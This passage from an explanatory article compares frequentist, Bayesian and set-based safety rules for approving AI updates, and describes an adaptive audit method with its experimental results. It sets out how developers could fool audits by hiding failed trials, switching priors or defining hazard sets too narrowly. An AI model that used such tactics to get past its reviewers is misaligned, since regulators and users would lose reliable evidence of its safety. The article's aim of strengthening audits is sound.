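The likelihood in the table is the formula for the probability of the data given each environment. An auditor has to check it separately from the prior, because a model that wrongly treats trials as independent can produce a confident answer under almost any prior.

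Recomputing the result is usually the easiest part for the first two definitions. It can be harder for the set-based definition, because finding the worst environment in sets like those of Petrik and colleagues is NP-hard in general. A formula like the one for cut-ins is much easier to check, since an auditor can calculate from a crash recording whether the system was required to avoid the collision.

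### Hidden attempts, convenient priors and narrow sets

Suppose an update fails 1.1% of the time, and the rule requires 300 clean trials. The developer restarts the count after every failure and submits only the final 300. Getting 300 clean trials in a row takes about 2,400 trials on average, including about 27 failures. An auditor who sees only the final 300 will correctly calculate a 95% upper limit of 0.994% on the failure rate and approve the update. An auditor with the full log would find a failure rate of about 1.1%.

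Sequestered data alone don't prevent this if the developer can keep requesting new tests. It would help if the auditor held the test data, or if each test were registered before it started. The log should also include tests that the developer stopped early.

Hidden failures would mislead a Bayesian auditor too. But if the auditor has all the data, restarting the count doesn't change the posterior probability, so the bigger concern is the prior. In the original example, 300 clean trials were enough under a uniform prior but not under a Beta(2, 50) prior. A developer who had planned to use the Beta(2, 50) prior could switch to the uniform one after the trials and pass an update that would otherwise have failed.

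A prior can also be less neutral than it seems. Viele's example is a Beta(ε, ε) prior, where ε is a tiny positive number. It counts as uninformative because its estimates nearly match the observed success rate. But after only five successes and no failures, it can give a 99.95% posterior probability that the true success rate is above 99.9%. An update could therefore pass a very strict requirement after five trials. Fixing the prior in advance wouldn't prevent this, so the auditor also has to simulate how the rule performs.

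The easiest way to cheat a set-based rule is to define the set too narrowly. If the cut-in formula assumed braking at 5 metres per second squared instead of 6, the limit at a speed difference of 10 metres per second would rise from 11.8 to 13.5 metres. Cut-ins between those distances would drop out of the set, although the system would be no safer. Carmakers can't do this under Regulation No. 157 because the regulators chose the numbers. The developer of a general-purpose model has more freedom because it judges which scenarios are foreseeable and which benchmarks are relevant.

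### What experience can refute

A frequentist guarantee allows errors in up to 5% of decisions, so one bad approval doesn't disprove it. An auditor has to count errors over many decisions. If the true error rate is 5% and the decisions are independent, ten or more false approvals among 100 submissions would occur about 3% of the time. Such a result would be good evidence that the procedure doesn't work as claimed.

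For the posterior guarantee, an auditor would instead count the bad updates among those approved. If every approved update had at least a 95% probability of being acceptable, at most about one in 20 should turn out bad. Six or more bad updates among 40 approvals would happen by chance only 1.4% of the time, again assuming independence, so that result would suggest that the prior or the likelihood was wrong. The auditor needs fewer records for this count because it doesn't include refusals.

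Both counts require knowing how good the deployed updates really were. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will monitor performance after an update, track harmful events for each version, and return to an earlier version if necessary. Monitoring provides little information about updates that the manufacturer never deployed, so an auditor can't use it to count the good updates that the procedure rejected.

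A single failure inside the set disproves a set-based claim. If the update fails outside the set, the claim was correct, but the set may have been too small. Someone has to decide whether to add the new case, and the existing version may not have passed a test for it either.

### An audit that looks for weak spots

An auditor who can run the system doesn't have to rely only on the developer's tests. Auditors often choose each new case based on earlier results and stop once they think they have enough evidence. Both practices violate the assumptions of ordinary statistical tests. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that allows both, using the same kind of betting as PACE.

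In this audit, a failure mode is a subgroup that makes up at least a share ε of all cases and has an average performance below a threshold q. The audit tests the hypothesis that the system has no failure mode against the hypothesis that the auditor's search will settle on one within m cases.

To test the first hypothesis, the auditor picks a subgroup, draws a random case from it and bets that the system will get it wrong. Suppose q is 80%, and the auditor bets as if the subgroup's accuracy were 50%. A wrong answer multiplies the auditor's wealth by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and a correct one by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. If the accuracy is really 80%, the average multiplier is

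0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 1

and it is lower if the accuracy is higher. So if there is no failure mode, the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, whichever subgroups the auditor tries. If the accuracy in the chosen subgroup is really 50%, it typically takes about 13 cases to reach 20.

The test of the second hypothesis starts at case m and bets on correct answers. The system passes the audit if the wealth from these bets reaches 20. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test could pass a good system before case m with a probability above the permitted error level, so an earlier verdict would be useless. The two hypotheses can't both be true, so each test can use the full 5% error level.

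Failing this audit is strong evidence of a failure mode, but passing it only means that this auditor's search didn't keep finding one. "Fail" and "pass" become equivalent to "unsafe" and "safe" only if the budget grows without limit and the auditor's strategy is certain to converge on a failure mode whenever one exists. A weak auditor could produce a meaningless pass. In the example with q at 80%, suppose the auditor bets as if accuracy were 90% but keeps choosing easy cases, which the system gets right 95% of the time. The system would typically pass the audit about 39 cases after the budget ran out, however badly it performed on other cases.

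### How the adaptive audit performed

Zhou and colleagues first simulated a system that answers questions from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. They made it less accurate in chemistry, to varying degrees, and ran each version 100 times. Their automatic auditor retrained a model after every answer to predict where the system would do badly. The auditor wasn't told which questions were about chemistry.

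The most successful version adjusted the size of its bets as it learned and allowed for an initial period without useful findings. It detected failure modes more often than audits with a fixed sampling plan. The fixed audits often passed systems that had a failure mode, and someone could easily mistake a pass for evidence of safety. An auditor who already knew the weak subgroup could detect the failure in as few as 15 to 25 cases.

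None of the methods reported a failure mode in a system that had none. With 100 repetitions, this result is still compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 3%, but the theorem already limits that rate to 5%. Better auditors needed more cases to pass a good system, because they kept finding its weaker areas.

The second experiment used a real language-model system that extracts information about patients' social circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. Human annotators had labelled 81 notes in 28 categories, giving 2,268 comparisons. The system agreed with the annotators 88% of the time overall, but accuracy in individual categories ranged from 58% to 100%. The threshold was 83%, so an audit based on the overall average would have passed the system. The adaptive auditor concentrated on the weak categories without being given the list of categories. It detected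 the problem more often than every other method except an auditor that was given the weak categories in advance.

This audit's guarantee is frequentist, but its requirement is set-based, because every subgroup larger than ε (5% in the experiments) has to meet the threshold. Smaller subgroups can have poor results without counting as failure modes. The audit tests one system against a fixed threshold. To audit an update, a regulator could score the difference between the new and old versions on each case, since the method extends to scores that aren't simply right or wrong.

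### Which definition should a regulator require?

The main argument for the frequentist definition is that it treats developers equally. Two developers with the same protocol and results get the same verdict, and the regulator doesn't have to decide whose prior is more reasonable. This matters when the developer has a financial interest in the answer. The drawbacks are that the developer may have to collect existing evidence again, and that the error level doesn't give the probability that an approved update is safe.

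The posterior definition does give that probability, if the prior and likelihood are right. It is most useful when new data are scarce and relevant evidence exists elsewhere. FDA's draft mentions trials in children and rare diseases, and data could also be scarce for an update that affects only a rare group of patients. The regulator would need the expertise to judge the prior and a way to be consistent across developers.

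A set-based rule suits dangers that are well understood and serious enough that a good average shouldn't excuse them. Anyone with a recording of a collision can check whether the rule was broken, without knowing the developer's prior or how many tests came before. But engineers have to know which situations to include, and it is much easier to describe one car cutting dangerously in front of another than every way a language model could give harmful advice.

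A regulator could require more than one definition, but applying them all to the same question may do little more than raise the threshold. In the failure-rate example, an update that must satisfy both the frequentist rule and the Bayesian rule with a Beta(2, 50) prior needs the 422 clean trials that the Bayesian rule requires, so a good update is less likely to pass than under the frequentist rule alone.

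It makes more sense to use each definition for a different purpose. For a driving system, a set-based rule could cover known hazards such as cut-ins, while a frequentist test bounds the overall collision rate on typical roads. A posterior analysis of the test results and monitoring data could then guide how widely to deploy the update. Each part can also expose a weakness in another. Simulated error rates can reveal a prior that approves updates too easily, and an adaptive audit can find a subgroup that the developer left out of the set.
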